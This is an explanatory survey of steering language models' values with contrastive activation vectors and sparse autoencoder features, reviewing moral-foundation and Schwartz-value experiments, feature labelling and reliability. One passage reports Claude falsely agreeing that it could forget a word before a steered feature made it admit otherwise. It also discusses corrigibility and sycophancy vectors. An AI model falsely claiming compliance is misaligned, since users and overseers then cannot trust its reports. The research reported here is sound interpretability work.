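# Sparse Autoencoder Features and Contrastive Vectors for Steering the Values of Language Models

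## What it means to shift a model's values, and the two tools for doing it

A large language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. For each token, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them from layer to layer until the last layer produces a probability for every possible next token. Developers usually change a model's behaviour by rewording the prompt or retraining the model's weights, the parameters that stay fixed while it runs. Steering instead edits the activations while the model runs, without changing the weights.

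Steering can shift the values a model expresses. For example, someone who wants a model to put more weight on fairness can add a contrastive vector, a direction computed from the difference between the model's activations on contrasting texts. Or they can use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that breaks activations down into many small units called features, and set a fairness-related feature to a chosen level. Researchers disagree about which works better, partly because they differ on what counts as a change in values.

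### What counts as a value

In steering experiments, researchers define a language model's values as a pattern in its answers on some test. They mostly leave aside whether the model has values in the way a person does. The readout is the test, and the value target is the attitude, moral concern or preference that the experimenter wants to strengthen or weaken.

Many moral readouts come from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that divides moral concern into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. (A recent revision splits fairness into equality and proportionality.) In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) steered 14 models toward and away from each foundation and measured the result with the MFQ-2, the theory's current questionnaire. They averaged the points on the rating scale, weighted by the probability the model gave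 each one, so they could detect a shift even when the most likely answer didn't change. They also asked about political ideology, but with only one question.

The main alternative is Shalom Schwartz's theory of ten basic values, which include security, benevolence, power and self-direction. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) explains that the ten combine into four broader values in two opposing pairs: openness to change against conservation, and self-enhancement against self-transcendence. The standard instrument is the Portrait Values Questionnaire. *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026) uses the 40-item version, in which respondents read descriptions of fictional people and rate on a six-point scale how much each one resembles them. The oppositions between values make side effects harder to interpret. The theory predicts that a push toward benevolence will lower the score for power, so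 it would be odd to count that drop as a malfunction.

Utilities fitted to choices avoid rating scales altogether. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and had 23 models pick the better of two, over and over, with the options in both orders. They then assumed that each outcome o has a utility that varies from one query to the next, following a normal distribution with mean μ(o) and variance σ²(o). The probability of choosing x over y is then

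P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Fitting the means and variances to the observed choices puts all the outcomes on one scale, and the quality of the fit shows how coherent the choices were. For the largest models the chance of a cycle (x over y, y over z, z over x) fell below 1%. These are still stated preferences, though. The models said which world they would prefer, and nothing happened as a result.

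### Scores and conduct

A change in a model's questionnaire score doesn't necessarily mean the model will act differently. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten frontier models the 40-item Portrait Values Questionnaire, then a series of decisions based on 3,000 advice-seeking Reddit posts, where each option expressed a different Schwartz value. The questionnaire profiles and the decision profiles correlated at only 0.32. The correlation for 47 human participants was 0.41, so the weak link between questionnaire answers and decisions isn't unique to models. The ten models also made nearly identical decisions (correlations of 0.99 or higher between any two), so the study is closer to one comparison repeated ten times than to ten independent comparisons.

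Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, reached a similar number with a different method. They measured the probability that eight open models assigned to prewritten replies to everyday user queries. An earlier study with human raters had tied these replies to particular values. The resulting ranking of values correlated at 0.31 with the ranking from the 40-item questionnaire, while the 40-item and 21-item questionnaires correlated at 0.74 with each other. The researchers attribute this to questionnaire items making it obvious what they measure, so that a model can answer them in a consistent and socially approved way. When they reworded the items to hide the target, answers about the same value agreed less. For people, the questionnaire did predict which replies participants would recognise as close to their own thinking.

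Both of these studies compare profiles of unsteered models. An intervention might still change both a model's score and its behavior. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) tested this with prompts in *The Personality Illusion*. Telling models to be agreeable sharply raised their self-reported agreeableness (a regression coefficient of 3.95), but barely changed their sycophancy on a conformity task (0.03, p = 0.67), which should also rise if models resemble people.

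Editing activations sometimes seems to reach deeper than a prompt does, but it can also move a model's words and choices in opposite directions. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) built a contrastive vector for altruism in Qwen 2.5-7B, a small open model, and had the model play the Dictator Game, in which one player receives $100 and decides how much to give away. Steering raised the average gift from $15 to as much as $55. They then steered the model toward forgiveness in trust games that followed a betrayal. The harder they steered, the more forgiving a second model rated its answers, but the less forgiving its actual choices became. The steered model wrote about rebuilding confidence while sending cautious sums of around $30. This result comes from one model and one automated judge, but it is the most direct evidence here because it tests the kind of intervention in question.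 An evaluation of a value shift should include at least one test in which the model has to choose something.

### Directions in the residual stream

Steering works because of how a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, passes information between layers. Each token position has a residual stream, a vector that every layer reads from and adds to. In GPT-2-XL, an older model that researchers often experiment on, this vector has 1,600 entries. An experimenter can add a vector to the stream too. If they add one at layer 13, all the later layers receive it as if an earlier layer had added it.

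For this to be useful, some vectors have to correspond to concepts. The linear representation hypothesis holds that a model represents concepts as directions in activation space. One can then measure a concept by how far the activation extends along its direction, and strengthen it by adding more of that direction. There is some evidence that moral concepts behave this way. Yu and colleagues computed a direction for each moral foundation from short vignettes, then tested the directions on Reddit posts that human annotators had labelled by foundation. In all seven of their base models, which had not been trained as assistants, posts about a foundation separated from a social-norms baseline along that foundation's direction. Some of the separations were slight, with a reported lower bound of 0.55 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

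A space with 1,600 dimensions has room for only 1,600 mutually perpendicular directions, but a language model evidently handles many more concepts than that. The superposition hypothesis is that networks fit in more concepts by using directions that are almost perpendicular. The overlap between these directions causes interference. If two concepts have directions with a cosine of 0.1 between them, adding ten units along one also adds one unit along the other. We should therefore expect any steering vector, whatever its source, to have some off-target effect, a change in something other than the value target.

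Neither hypothesis is settled. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) describes the linear one as somewhat contested. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) relied on both hypotheses to build the best-known set of features. They considered the hypotheses useful in practice but not much tested.

### The sparse autoencoder

If each activation is the sum of a few directions from a very large stock, then it should be possible to learn the stock from the activations alone. A sparse autoencoder attempts this. It is a wide two-layer network that takes in an activation and tries to rebuild it from a small number of active units. In Jørgensen and Hansen's notation, the encoder and the decoder are

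z = σ(xW_enc + b_enc)

x̂ = zW_dec + b_dec

Here x is the model's activation at one layer and one token, a row of d_model numbers. The encoder matrix W_enc has one column for each feature, so the product xW_enc scores how well x matches the pattern each feature detects, and b_enc shifts each score by a learned amount. The function σ then sets weak scores to zero. The simplest version, ReLU, zeroes all negative scores, and a variant called JumpReLU also zeroes positive scores below a learned threshold. The result, z, is a list of d_SAE activation levels, one per feature, which is far longer than x but nearly all zeros.

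The decoder goes the other way. Each row of W_dec is the decoder direction of one feature, the vector that this feature contributes to the rebuilt activation. The decoder multiplies each direction by its feature's level, adds up the results and adds a constant vector b_dec. The sum x̂ is the reconstruction. Training adjusts both matrices, both offsets and any thresholds to minimise

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀

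The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second counts the active features, and λ sets the tradeoff between reducing error and using fewer features. Templeton and colleagues instead penalized the sum of the activation levels, each multiplied by the length of its decoder direction. Without that multiplication, training could make the penalty arbitrarily small by shrinking the levels and lengthening the directions to compensate.

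Nothing in the objective refers to meaning. The autoencoder is trained without labels for concepts such as fairness or bridges, and people (or other language models) label its features afterwards by looking at the texts on which each feature is active. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that a good score on the objective is only a proxy for features that humans can interpret.

The team trained three dictionaries, with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from the AI company Anthropic. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so the dictionaries may miss up to 35% of it. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the features never activated on a sample of 10 million tokens. The team thought it quite likely that they were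 still orders of magnitude short of finding every feature in the model, so a dictionary may not contain a feature for the particular value someone wants to steer.

### Starting from examples, starting from a dictionary

To make a contrastive vector, the operator collects texts that express the value target and texts that are as similar as possible but express its opposite or something neutral. The operator runs the model on both sets, averages the residual stream at some layer for each set, and subtracts the second average from the first. Adding a multiple of the result during later runs pushes the model toward the value, and subtracting it pushes the model away. The method takes little compute. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) reports that each vector took less than five minutes to make on a single graphics processor. But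 the operator has to know beforehand what to look for, and the vector captures every systematic difference between the two sets of texts, including unintended differences in tone or length.

Training the SAE comes first, takes most of the compute, and doesn't depend on which value the operator wants to shift. Once the dictionary exists, the operator searches it for a feature whose activating texts match the value target, then clamps that feature, holding its activation at a fixed level for every input. The search can find features that no one would have thought to write examples for. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude to forget a word, and it falsely agreed. Among the features active at that moment, they found one for internal conflict. When they clamped it to twice its maximum activation, Claude revealed the word and wrote that it could not really forget it. Both tools edit the residual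 stream along a single direction, but they differ in where that direction comes from and what is known about it.

The contrastive approach is older. Researchers were doing arithmetic on word vectors in 2013, and a few years later others found directions that added smiles to generated faces. Early work on steering language models often ran an optimisation for every new vector. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) replaced the optimisation with a single subtraction and called the method activation addition. They subtracted a model's activations on the prompt "Hate" from those on "Love", and adding the difference to its activations as it continued the phrase "I hate you because" turned the continuation into a declaration of love.

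A vector made from a single pair of prompts is noisy, so later in 2023 Panickssery and colleagues averaged over hundreds of pairs. The two prompts in each pair were the same multiple-choice question with different answer letters at the end. They added the resulting vector at every position after the user's prompt and called the method contrastive activation addition. In the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 Chat, their vector for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction and modification) raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83. The sycophancy vector slightly lowered the probability of the sycophantic answer, from 0.63 to 0.60, instead of raising it.

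Sparse autoencoders had worked on small language models by 2023, and in May 2024 Templeton and colleagues showed that they also worked on a production model. Their most famous feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Clamping it to ten times its maximum activation led Claude to identify itself as the bridge. Anthropic let the public try the effect for 24 hours in *Golden Gate Claude*, which might advise a user who asked how to spend $10 to drive across the bridge and pay the toll. Anthropic described the edit as "precise, surgical", which was true in that it changed only one feature, but the model also brought up the bridge in answers to most other questions.

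Some features closer to values also had unexpected effects. One, which the team labelled "gender bias awareness", is active on text that discusses gender disparities in professions. By default, Claude alternated between "he" and "she" when completing a sentence about a nurse. With the feature at five times its maximum, it chose "she" and explained that nursing has historically been a female profession. An operator hoping for fairer answers might well turn this feature up without expecting that effect.

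Templeton and colleagues briefly compared the two tools. For a few concepts, they built difference vectors from the same handful of examples they had used to find the features. They could not interpret the vectors, and most of the vectors failed to steer the model as expected, although the features had succeeded. But contrastive activation addition uses hundreds of examples, and the team limited its conclusion to cases where examples are scarce.

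It therefore remained unclear which tool moves a value target more, which has fewer side effects, and which is easier for others to check. Steering strength may be a clamp level for a feature and a multiplier for a vector, so equal numbers on the two scales don't imply equal steering. A fair comparison sets both tools to produce the same shift on the value target and then measures what else has changed, including how much fluency and general ability the model has lost. Auditability, meaning how far a reviewer can tell what an intervention contains and predict what it will do, needs a separate test because a readable label can still mislead.

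## How to build a contrastive vector for a value

The subtraction behind a contrastive vector is easy. It is harder to choose which texts to compare, which token's activations to keep, how to scale the result and which layer to use, and most problems come from the texts.

### From texts to a direction

To build a vector for loyalty, for example, the operator needs a positive set A of texts about loyalty and a negative set B of texts to compare them with. Yu and colleagues started from a published collection of one-sentence moral vignettes in which someone violates either a moral foundation or only a social convention. They had a language model write more vignettes in the same style until each category had a little over 200, and human experts reviewed the additions.

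Next, the operator chooses which token's activations to use. Yu and colleagues used the last token of each scene, because by then the model has processed the whole text. Panickssery and colleagues used the answer letter at the end of their multiple-choice questions. Some researchers instead average over all the tokens, which includes activations from words before the value is apparent.

At layer ℓ, the vector is the difference of the two means:

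v_ℓ = (1/|A|) Σ_{i∈A} h_ℓ(i) − (1/|B|) Σ_{j∈B} h_ℓ(j)

Here h_ℓ(i) is the residual stream at layer ℓ and the chosen token of text i, and |A| and |B| are the numbers of texts in the two sets. If the texts come in pairs, averaging the differences within the pairs gives the same vector.

Adding the unscaled v_ℓ once moves the average of B onto the average of A. Many researchers first divide the vector by its length, so that one unit of steering strength is the same distance for every value. The original length is worth recording before this step. When the pairs' differences point in different directions, they partly cancel and their average is short, which is an early warning that the vector may not work well.

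Each layer has its own such vector. To choose one, Yu and colleagues steered at each layer with seven strengths, from −0.2 to 0.2 times the usual length of that layer's activations, and fitted a straight line to the change in the questionnaire score. Among the layers where the line fitted well (R² of at least 0.9), they kept the one with the steepest upward slope per unit of added vector. But they chose the layer using the same questionnaire that they used to report the effect, so the reported slopes are the best of dozens of attempts and are probably slightly too high.

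In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) built their vectors from about five-sixths of their scenarios, chose the layers and the strength on 132 others, and evaluated the result on a further 132. Using separate scenarios for each step is safer and requires only some extra texts.

### What the negative texts decide

Subtraction removes whatever the positive and negative texts have in common, so the vector's meaning depends as much on the negative texts as on the positive ones. A "loyalty vector" can therefore be any of several directions, depending on which texts are used.

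If the positive texts express loyalty and the negative texts describe betrayal, both sets are about ties to a group, so that topic cancels out. The vector then captures the stance for or against loyalty, along with any other difference between the sets, such as a warmer tone in the loyal texts. If the negative texts are instead about care, fairness, authority and sanctity, both sets are moral, and the vector captures what distinguishes loyalty from other moral concerns. If they describe breaches of convention, such as wearing pyjamas to a meeting, the vector captures both loyalty and the difference between moral and trivial matters.

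A little algebra shows how the last two are related. Let μ_L be the average activation on loyalty texts, μ_O the average on texts about the other foundations, and μ_N the average on texts about conventions. Then

μ_L − μ_N = (μ_L − μ_O) + (μ_O − μ_N)

The vector for loyalty against convention equals the vector for loyalty against the other foundations plus a vector for morality in general. Adding the first vector should therefore tend to raise the other foundations too. That's fine for an operator who wants the model to treat loyalty as a serious moral matter, but not for one who wants it to choose loyalty over care when the two conflict.

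Some values are hard to separate with a contrastive vector. Yu and colleagues also built vectors between pairs of moral foundations and measured how far apart labelled Reddit posts fell along them. Posts about loyalty and posts about authority were at most 0.27 standard deviations apart in all 14 models. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the gap was 0.07, compared with 0.82 between sanctity and authority. Steering such a model toward loyalty is likely to move authority as well.

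### A confound in two dimensions

Real activations have thousands of dimensions, but two are enough to show how an unwanted difference gets into a vector. Suppose the first axis represents the value and the second represents formality. The positive texts come from essays and average (3, 2), while the negative texts come from chat messages and average (1, 0). The difference is (2, 2), so steering with it adds as much formality as value. Normalising the vector to (0.71, 0.71) doesn't change its direction, and using more texts from the same two sources only makes the estimate of (2, 2) more precise.

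The operator can fix this by rewriting each negative text in the register of its positive partner. The negatives then average (1, 2), and the difference becomes (2, 0), which reflects only the value. The formula uses only the two averages, so it doesn't require pairs, but writing in pairs is a convenient way to make the averages agree on everything except the value. Likewise, in multiple-choice texts, the effect of the answer letter cancels out if the loyal answer is A in half the questions and B in the other half.

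Matching is rarely perfect. Yu and colleagues gave all their scenes the same one-sentence format and then checked length and sentiment. They concluded that the moral scenes don't share a negative tone that could explain all the vectors, and their numbers support this. But a single vector can still carry a confound. Their loyalty scenes averaged 14.7 words and their convention scenes 11.9, a gap of about 1.7 standard deviations. The loyalty scenes also scored 0.21 on a sentiment scale from −1 to 1, against 0.01 for the convention scenes. So a vector computed from these two sets may encode length and positive sentiment as well as loyalty.

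An operator can match the two sets of examples only on the confounds they have thought of. Sparse autoencoder features offer another way to find and remove confounds, described in the next section.

### One pair or many

Even with well-matched texts, a vector from a single pair is noisy, and averaging over more pairs reduces the noise. Braun (2026) measured how quickly in a master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. For each of 36 behaviours, Braun computed a reference vector from 500 pairs of activations in Llama 2-7B-Chat and compared it with vectors from smaller random subsets of those pairs. For most behaviours, the cosine similarity passed 0.9 at 100 pairs and 0.95 at 150. These figures are slightly high because the reference includes the pairs in each subset, but 150 pairs is a reasonable target.

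*Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (Andersen and Dichas, 2026) shows what can happen with a single pair. Andersen and Dichas gave six open models the Norwegian version of the older, 30-item Moral Foundations Questionnaire and compared their answers with those of 1,282 Norwegians. Each foundation gets a score from 6 to 36. The questionnaire also has two control items with obvious answers, to catch people who aren't paying attention. Three of the models failed these items, but their scores still looked fairly human because they gave middling answers to everything.

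The researchers tried to move the scores of the three models that passed, using prompts and vectors. In one prompt, they told the model that it was an adult Norwegian who had been picked at random for a survey and had a moderate moral outlook typical of the country. The prompt contained no information about how Norwegians had answered. They measured the distance to the Norwegian average as a squared Mahalanobis distance, d², which gives less weight to deviations in directions where people vary a lot. The prompt cut d² by 44% for Gemma 4 E4B, 62% for Qwen3-14B and 77% for Qwen3-8B.

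The researchers built each vector from one pair of sentences, averaging the activations over all their tokens. For loyalty, the first sentence was, in translation, "I am deeply loyal to my family, my group and my country", with a promise never to let them down, and the second was about betraying all three without hesitation. They added five times the vector at layer 15 to push Gemma toward loyalty, and subtracted the same amount to push it toward betrayal. Gemma answered as follows.

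| Gemma 4 E4B | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Sanctity | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 34.7 | 34.7 | 24.2 | 22.1 | 24.7 | 5.42 |
| Toward loyalty | 27.0 | 26.9 | 29.9 | 30.4 | 30.6 | 5.67 |
| Toward betrayal | 29.9 | 29.7 | 25.2 | 25.4 | 26.3 | 1.87 |
| Norwegian average | 26.7 | 27.0 | 21.6 | 22.0 | 20.0 | – |

The push toward loyalty raised loyalty by 5.7 points, but it also raised authority by 8.4 and sanctity by 5.9. The push toward betrayal should have lowered loyalty by a similar amount, but it raised loyalty by 1.0. Both pushes also narrowed the gap between the highest and lowest foundations, from 12.6 points without steering to 3.7 after the push toward loyalty and 4.7 after the push toward betrayal.

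In the two Qwen models, the five scores became nearly equal, within 0.13 points of each other with the loyalty vector added and within 0.04 with it subtracted. Vectors for the two broader clusters of foundations (care and fairness in one, loyalty, authority and sanctity in the other) lowered Qwen3-14B's scores to about 8.8 and 7.0, close to the minimum of 6.

Judged by d² alone, a bad intervention can look successful. When Gemma was steered toward betrayal, its d² to the Norwegian average fell from 5.42 to 1.87 because flattening lowered its high care and fairness scores toward the human ones.

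This was a weak test of contrastive vectors in general. Andersen and Dichas used one pair per vector and the same layer for every model, and they acknowledge that the single pair may explain the collapse. They also used the lowest of four strengths they had tried on NorMistral-7B, one of the models that had failed the control items. An even lower strength might have worked better on the Qwen models. Still, the study shows that a quickly built vector can fail badly where a quickly written prompt succeeds. When they described the same two clusters in persona prompts, the scores moved in the intended directions in all three models.

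### A more careful set of value vectors

Poole and Jahanbakhsh put much more work into their vectors. They wanted a model's advice to reflect the values of the person asking, and they took their list of 19 values from a refined version of Schwartz's theory. They generated 1,501 scenarios in which two values conflict, each with two short pieces of advice, one supporting each value. For each of the 19 values, they collected about 137 of these pairs in which one piece of advice strongly expressed the value and the other did not.

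The two values in a scenario always came from different regions of Schwartz's circle, so the negative advice usually expresses a competing value. A vector for achievement built this way therefore represents something like "achievement rather than the values it competes with", and some spillover onto other values is part of the design.

The researchers took the activation difference for each pair, then computed the vectors by applying principal component analysis to these differences rather than averaging them. Principal component analysis finds the line along which a set of points varies most. When the differences mostly agree, this line can lie close to their mean, but the two methods can also give different directions.

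To test the vectors, the researchers drew 152 varied value profiles from a survey of 959 Americans. For each scenario, they picked the two relevant values that mattered most to the person and added both vectors across six middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A second model rated how strongly each reply expressed each value. The alignment score is the rank correlation between these ratings and the person's profile. A third model rated the logic of each reply from 1 to 5.

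The main baseline was preference fine-tuning. For each value, the researchers used direct preference optimisation to train a small set of extra weights (a LoRA adapter) to favour the positive advice over the negative. They also tried a prompt that named the two target values and up to two relevant values that the person cared less about.

| Method (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) | Alignment | Logic |
|---|---|---|
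| No personalisation | 0.131 | 4.00 |
| Vectors | 0.336 | 3.46 |
| Prompt naming the values | 0.372 | 3.81 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.377 | 3.70 |
| Vectors and prompt | 0.478 | 3.16 |
| Fine-tuning and prompt | 0.522 | 3.41 |

The vectors more than doubled the alignment score, but the prompt and fine-tuning each did slightly better and lowered the logic score much less. The strongest evidence for the vectors is that adding them to the prompt raised alignment by 0.106 over the prompt alone. This gain nearly disappeared on a second model, Qwen3-8B, where adding the vectors raised alignment only from 0.541 to 0.543, while logic fell from 3.49 to 2.74. The researchers had tuned the steering settings less thoroughly for Qwen, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to the vectors.

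In one of their examples of lost logic, a user has been offered a six-month residency but helps three older neighbours with their medication and looks after a sister's newborn twins in the evenings. Steered toward achievement and self-direction, the model wrote about career growth and never mentioned the neighbours or the twins. The automatic judge may overstate such losses, since it gave the combination of fine-tuning and prompt 3.41 for logic and human raters gave it 3.88. However, the human raters didn't rate any steered replies.

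The vectors also worked better for some people than for others. On Qwen3-8B, steered replies reached an alignment of 0.49 for people whose top value was tolerance, but only 0.17 for those whose top value was dominance. Prompting and fine-tuning had similar gaps. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that the model's cautious, prosocial defaults interfere.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

All these results are averages, which hide a lot of variation between inputs. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured the effect of steering on individual questions. They built difference-of-means vectors for the same 36 behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat, with 250 training examples each, and tested each vector on 500 new questions. On about a third of the questions, steering lowered the model's score for the answer that matched the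 behaviour, relative to the other answer. The share ranged from 3% for the most reliable behaviour to 50% for the least reliable. Many of these shifts may have been too small to change the model's answer.

Better prompts for the training texts didn't solve the problem. The team compared seven prompt formats, with and without instructions, worked examples and a filled-in answer. All seven helped on average, and none was clearly best. The vectors that different formats produced for the same behaviour often pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86. Two nearly perpendicular vectors can apparently steer the same behaviour about equally well, so it would be a mistake to treat any one of them as the only direction for a value.

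What did predict reliability was the geometry of the training activations, which an operator already has before any steering. One useful measure is the average cosine similarity between each pair's difference and the final vector. For the behaviours that were easiest to steer, the pairs mostly agreed with the vector. For the hardest ones they scattered, and some were perpendicular to it. Another is how well the positive and negative activations separate when projected onto the vector:

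d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √((s₊² + s₋²)/2)

where m₊ and m₋ are the means of the two projected sets and s₊² and s₋² are their variances. Behaviours with a higher d′ had larger effects and fewer questions that moved the wrong way. Braun later found that the easily steered behaviours also needed fewer pairs to give a stable vector. This makes sense, since steering adds the same vector to every input. If a model represents a value differently in different contexts, no single shift will suit all of them.

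Neither measure has a set threshold, and the evidence for both comes from one 2023 model answering multiple-choice questions, but they take little enough compute to run every time. If the pairs give different directions, the target value may be too broad. Splitting "loyalty" into loyalty to family and loyalty to country, for example, might give two vectors that each work better than the original.

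After steering, an operator can check for the failures seen in the Norwegian study. The operator can plot the answers item by item to detect a flat profile that an average would hide, and subtract the vector as well as add it to see whether the score moves both ways. Repeating the control items with steering on shows whether the model is still answering the questions at all.

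## How to choose sparse autoencoder features for a value

An operator builds a contrastive vector from scratch but picks a sparse autoencoder feature from an existing dictionary. Many of the experiments below use Gemma Scope, a public set of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models. Its smaller dictionaries have 16,384 features per layer, and several of those features may look relevant to a value such as fairness. The obvious way to choose among them is to read their labels.

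### What a label is based on

Nobody can read through millions of features, so language models write most of the labels. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) describes the usual procedure. A program collects passages on which a feature is strongly active, and a language model writes a short description of what they have in common. The language model then uses this description to predict the feature's activation on other passages. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. The website Neuronpedia publishes labels for many open models, so an operator can search them for "fairness" without writing any examples or running the model.

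This procedure uses only the feature's activations, so even a label with a high score may not predict the effect of turning the feature up. The label can also misdescribe the activations. In Llama 3.1, Ronge and colleagues found a feature labeled "references to coffee" that also activates on coffins, because it responds to the letters "coff". They note that researchers at Anthropic have suggested treating automatic labels as hypotheses.

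Labels can also come from tagged text, such as Stack Exchange posts, instead of a language model. Jørgensen and Hansen regard features as linear probes without known labels, and someone with tagged text could match the features to the tags. These labels would be easier to check, but they would still describe only when a feature is active.

A feature related to a value may also detect the topic rather than a stance on it. Texts that mention fairness include arguments for it, complaints about its drawbacks and jokes mocking it. A feature that activates on all of them detects the topic of fairness, and increasing its activation may make the model mention fairness more often without making it choose the fairer option.

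Steering with a feature may also push the model toward something other than what the feature detects, because the encoder determines what it detects and the decoder determines the direction of the push. *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (Chalnev, Siu and Conmy, 2024) describes a feature in Gemma-2-2B that activates on months in dates, such as "1st of January", but makes the model write the digits of years when used for steering. This makes sense because the model predicts the next token, and a year often follows a month. Another feature activates on "say" and steers the model toward "hello". Similarly, a feature that activates on accusations of unfairness might lead the model to write a denial or an apology.

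*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) proved a general version of this point: scores computed only from activations and outputs on ordinary text do not, in general, determine what an intervention will do. In one of the paper's examples, two entries of an activation always hold the same number on ordinary text, and the later layers use only the second. However much ordinary text is used, both entries predict the output equally well, so any score of this kind will rate them equally. But adding to the second entry changes the output, while adding to the first has no effect.

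### Testing what a feature does to the output

The alternative is to turn each candidate feature up and see what changes. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) made this quick enough to run on thousands of features. It distinguishes input features, which mainly detect patterns in the text, from output features, which mainly influence what the model writes next, and scores each feature for both roles.

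Both scores use a list ℓ of 20 tokens. To get the list, the researchers multiply the feature's decoder direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activations into token scores, and keep the 20 highest-scoring tokens. (This shortcut, which skips the layers in between, is known as the logit lens.) The input score is then

S_in = |{t ∈ T : t ∈ ℓ}| / |T|

where T contains the token with the highest activation in each of 20 to 100 sentences on which the feature is strongly active. A score of 1 means that the feature detects the same tokens that its decoder direction favours.

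For the output score, they give the model a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and turn the feature up by ten times the highest activation of any feature on that prompt. They find the token from ℓ that ranks highest in the model's predictions, note its rank r and probability p, and compute

P = (1 − r/|V|) · p

S_out = P(steered) − P(unsteered)

where |V| is the size of the vocabulary. A high output score means that turning the feature up makes at least one of its own top tokens a likely next word.

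Few features have both a high input score and a high output score. Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, 6,800 in total, and most scored near zero on at least one measure. Features in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores, and those in the last third tended to have high output scores. A feature that activates on "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. When the researchers amplified it enough, the model repeated the word "school", as if continuing from "primary" each time. A feature for "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it led the model to write a coherent sentence that mentioned hair.

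The researchers then tested whether output scores help choose features for steering. They used AxBench, a steering benchmark that pairs each concept with one feature. A language model rated the steered text for presence of the concept, fluency and instruction following. The table shows the average combined scores on Gemma-2-9B.

| Features used | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| All, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
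| All, as Arad and colleagues measured | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement over AxBench's published figures, but compared with their own run without a filter, scores rose by a factor of only about 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. These averages cover only the concepts whose features passed the filter. An operator who wants to steer fairness can't drop that concept when its feature fails, so the filter helps only if another fairness feature passes.

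The output score also has little to do with stance. A fairness feature might have "fair", "fairness" and "unfair" among its top tokens, and it would pass if any of these became likely after "In my experience,". The score can rule out features that barely affect the output, but the operator still needs a way to measure the value itself.

Guo and colleagues offer a way to estimate the effect on any chosen output, which could be such a readout. Let F be the log-probability of an answer that favours fairness minus that of an answer that doesn't. Adding a small amount ε of feature j's decoder direction d_j changes F by roughly

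ε · d_j · E[∇F]

where ∇F is the gradient, which measures how quickly F changes as the activation moves in each direction, and E is the average over prompts. The gradient takes one backward pass per prompt, and the operator can then multiply it by every decoder direction in the dictionary to rank all the features at once.

Guo and colleagues set single features to zero in four models, on tasks such as recalling capitals and doing arithmetic, and looked at the cases where the output changed. The gradient correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91–97% of these cases, but a linear regression of the output on the feature's activation did so in only 17–35%. The regression did worse than guessing partly because it used only the last token. It often predicted no change for features that were active earlier in the prompt, and they counted those predictions as wrong.

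The gradient estimate is meant for small edits. It remained useful for steering at a feature's maximum observed activation, but at five times that amount it was off by more than half for most features. Templeton and colleagues set some of their features to five or ten times the maximum. The gradient can therefore produce a shortlist, but the operator has to test those features at the intended strength. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) adds that a feature's effects can vary from input to input, so it's worth checking whether they follow a common pattern.

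### The same feature at other strengths

A steering test at only one strength can also mislead. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) steered features across a range of positive and negative strengths, alone and in groups, and compared them with random directions. They call the resulting table of conditions a steering grid.

One feature in Qwen3-1.7B was labelled "AI self-disclaimer" because it was most active on phrases such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". The model was then asked eight questions about itself, such as whether it was sentient, 12 times each at every steering strength. The strengths are multiples of the feature's unit-length decoder direction, and the model's activations at the feature's layer have an average length of about 1,577.

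| Strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

Disclaimers became rarer whether the feature was turned up or down. If the feature simply controlled disclaimers, turning it up should have kept them common. At +500, the model often wrote that it was deep in contemplation and pondering the nature of thought. Only 12 of these 96 answers were free of repetitive phrasing, compared with 89 of 96 without steering, so some of the change was deterioration.

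The result was cleaner in Gemma-2-2B. Subtracting 200 units of a feature with a similar label lowered the disclaimer rate from 97.2% to 61.1% and raised the share of answers written in a collective "we" voice from 5.6% to 100%. The vocabulary stayed almost as varied as before. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that such a label describes the conditions under which the feature normally activates (its activation regime), not a causal axis along which the behaviour steadily rises or falls.

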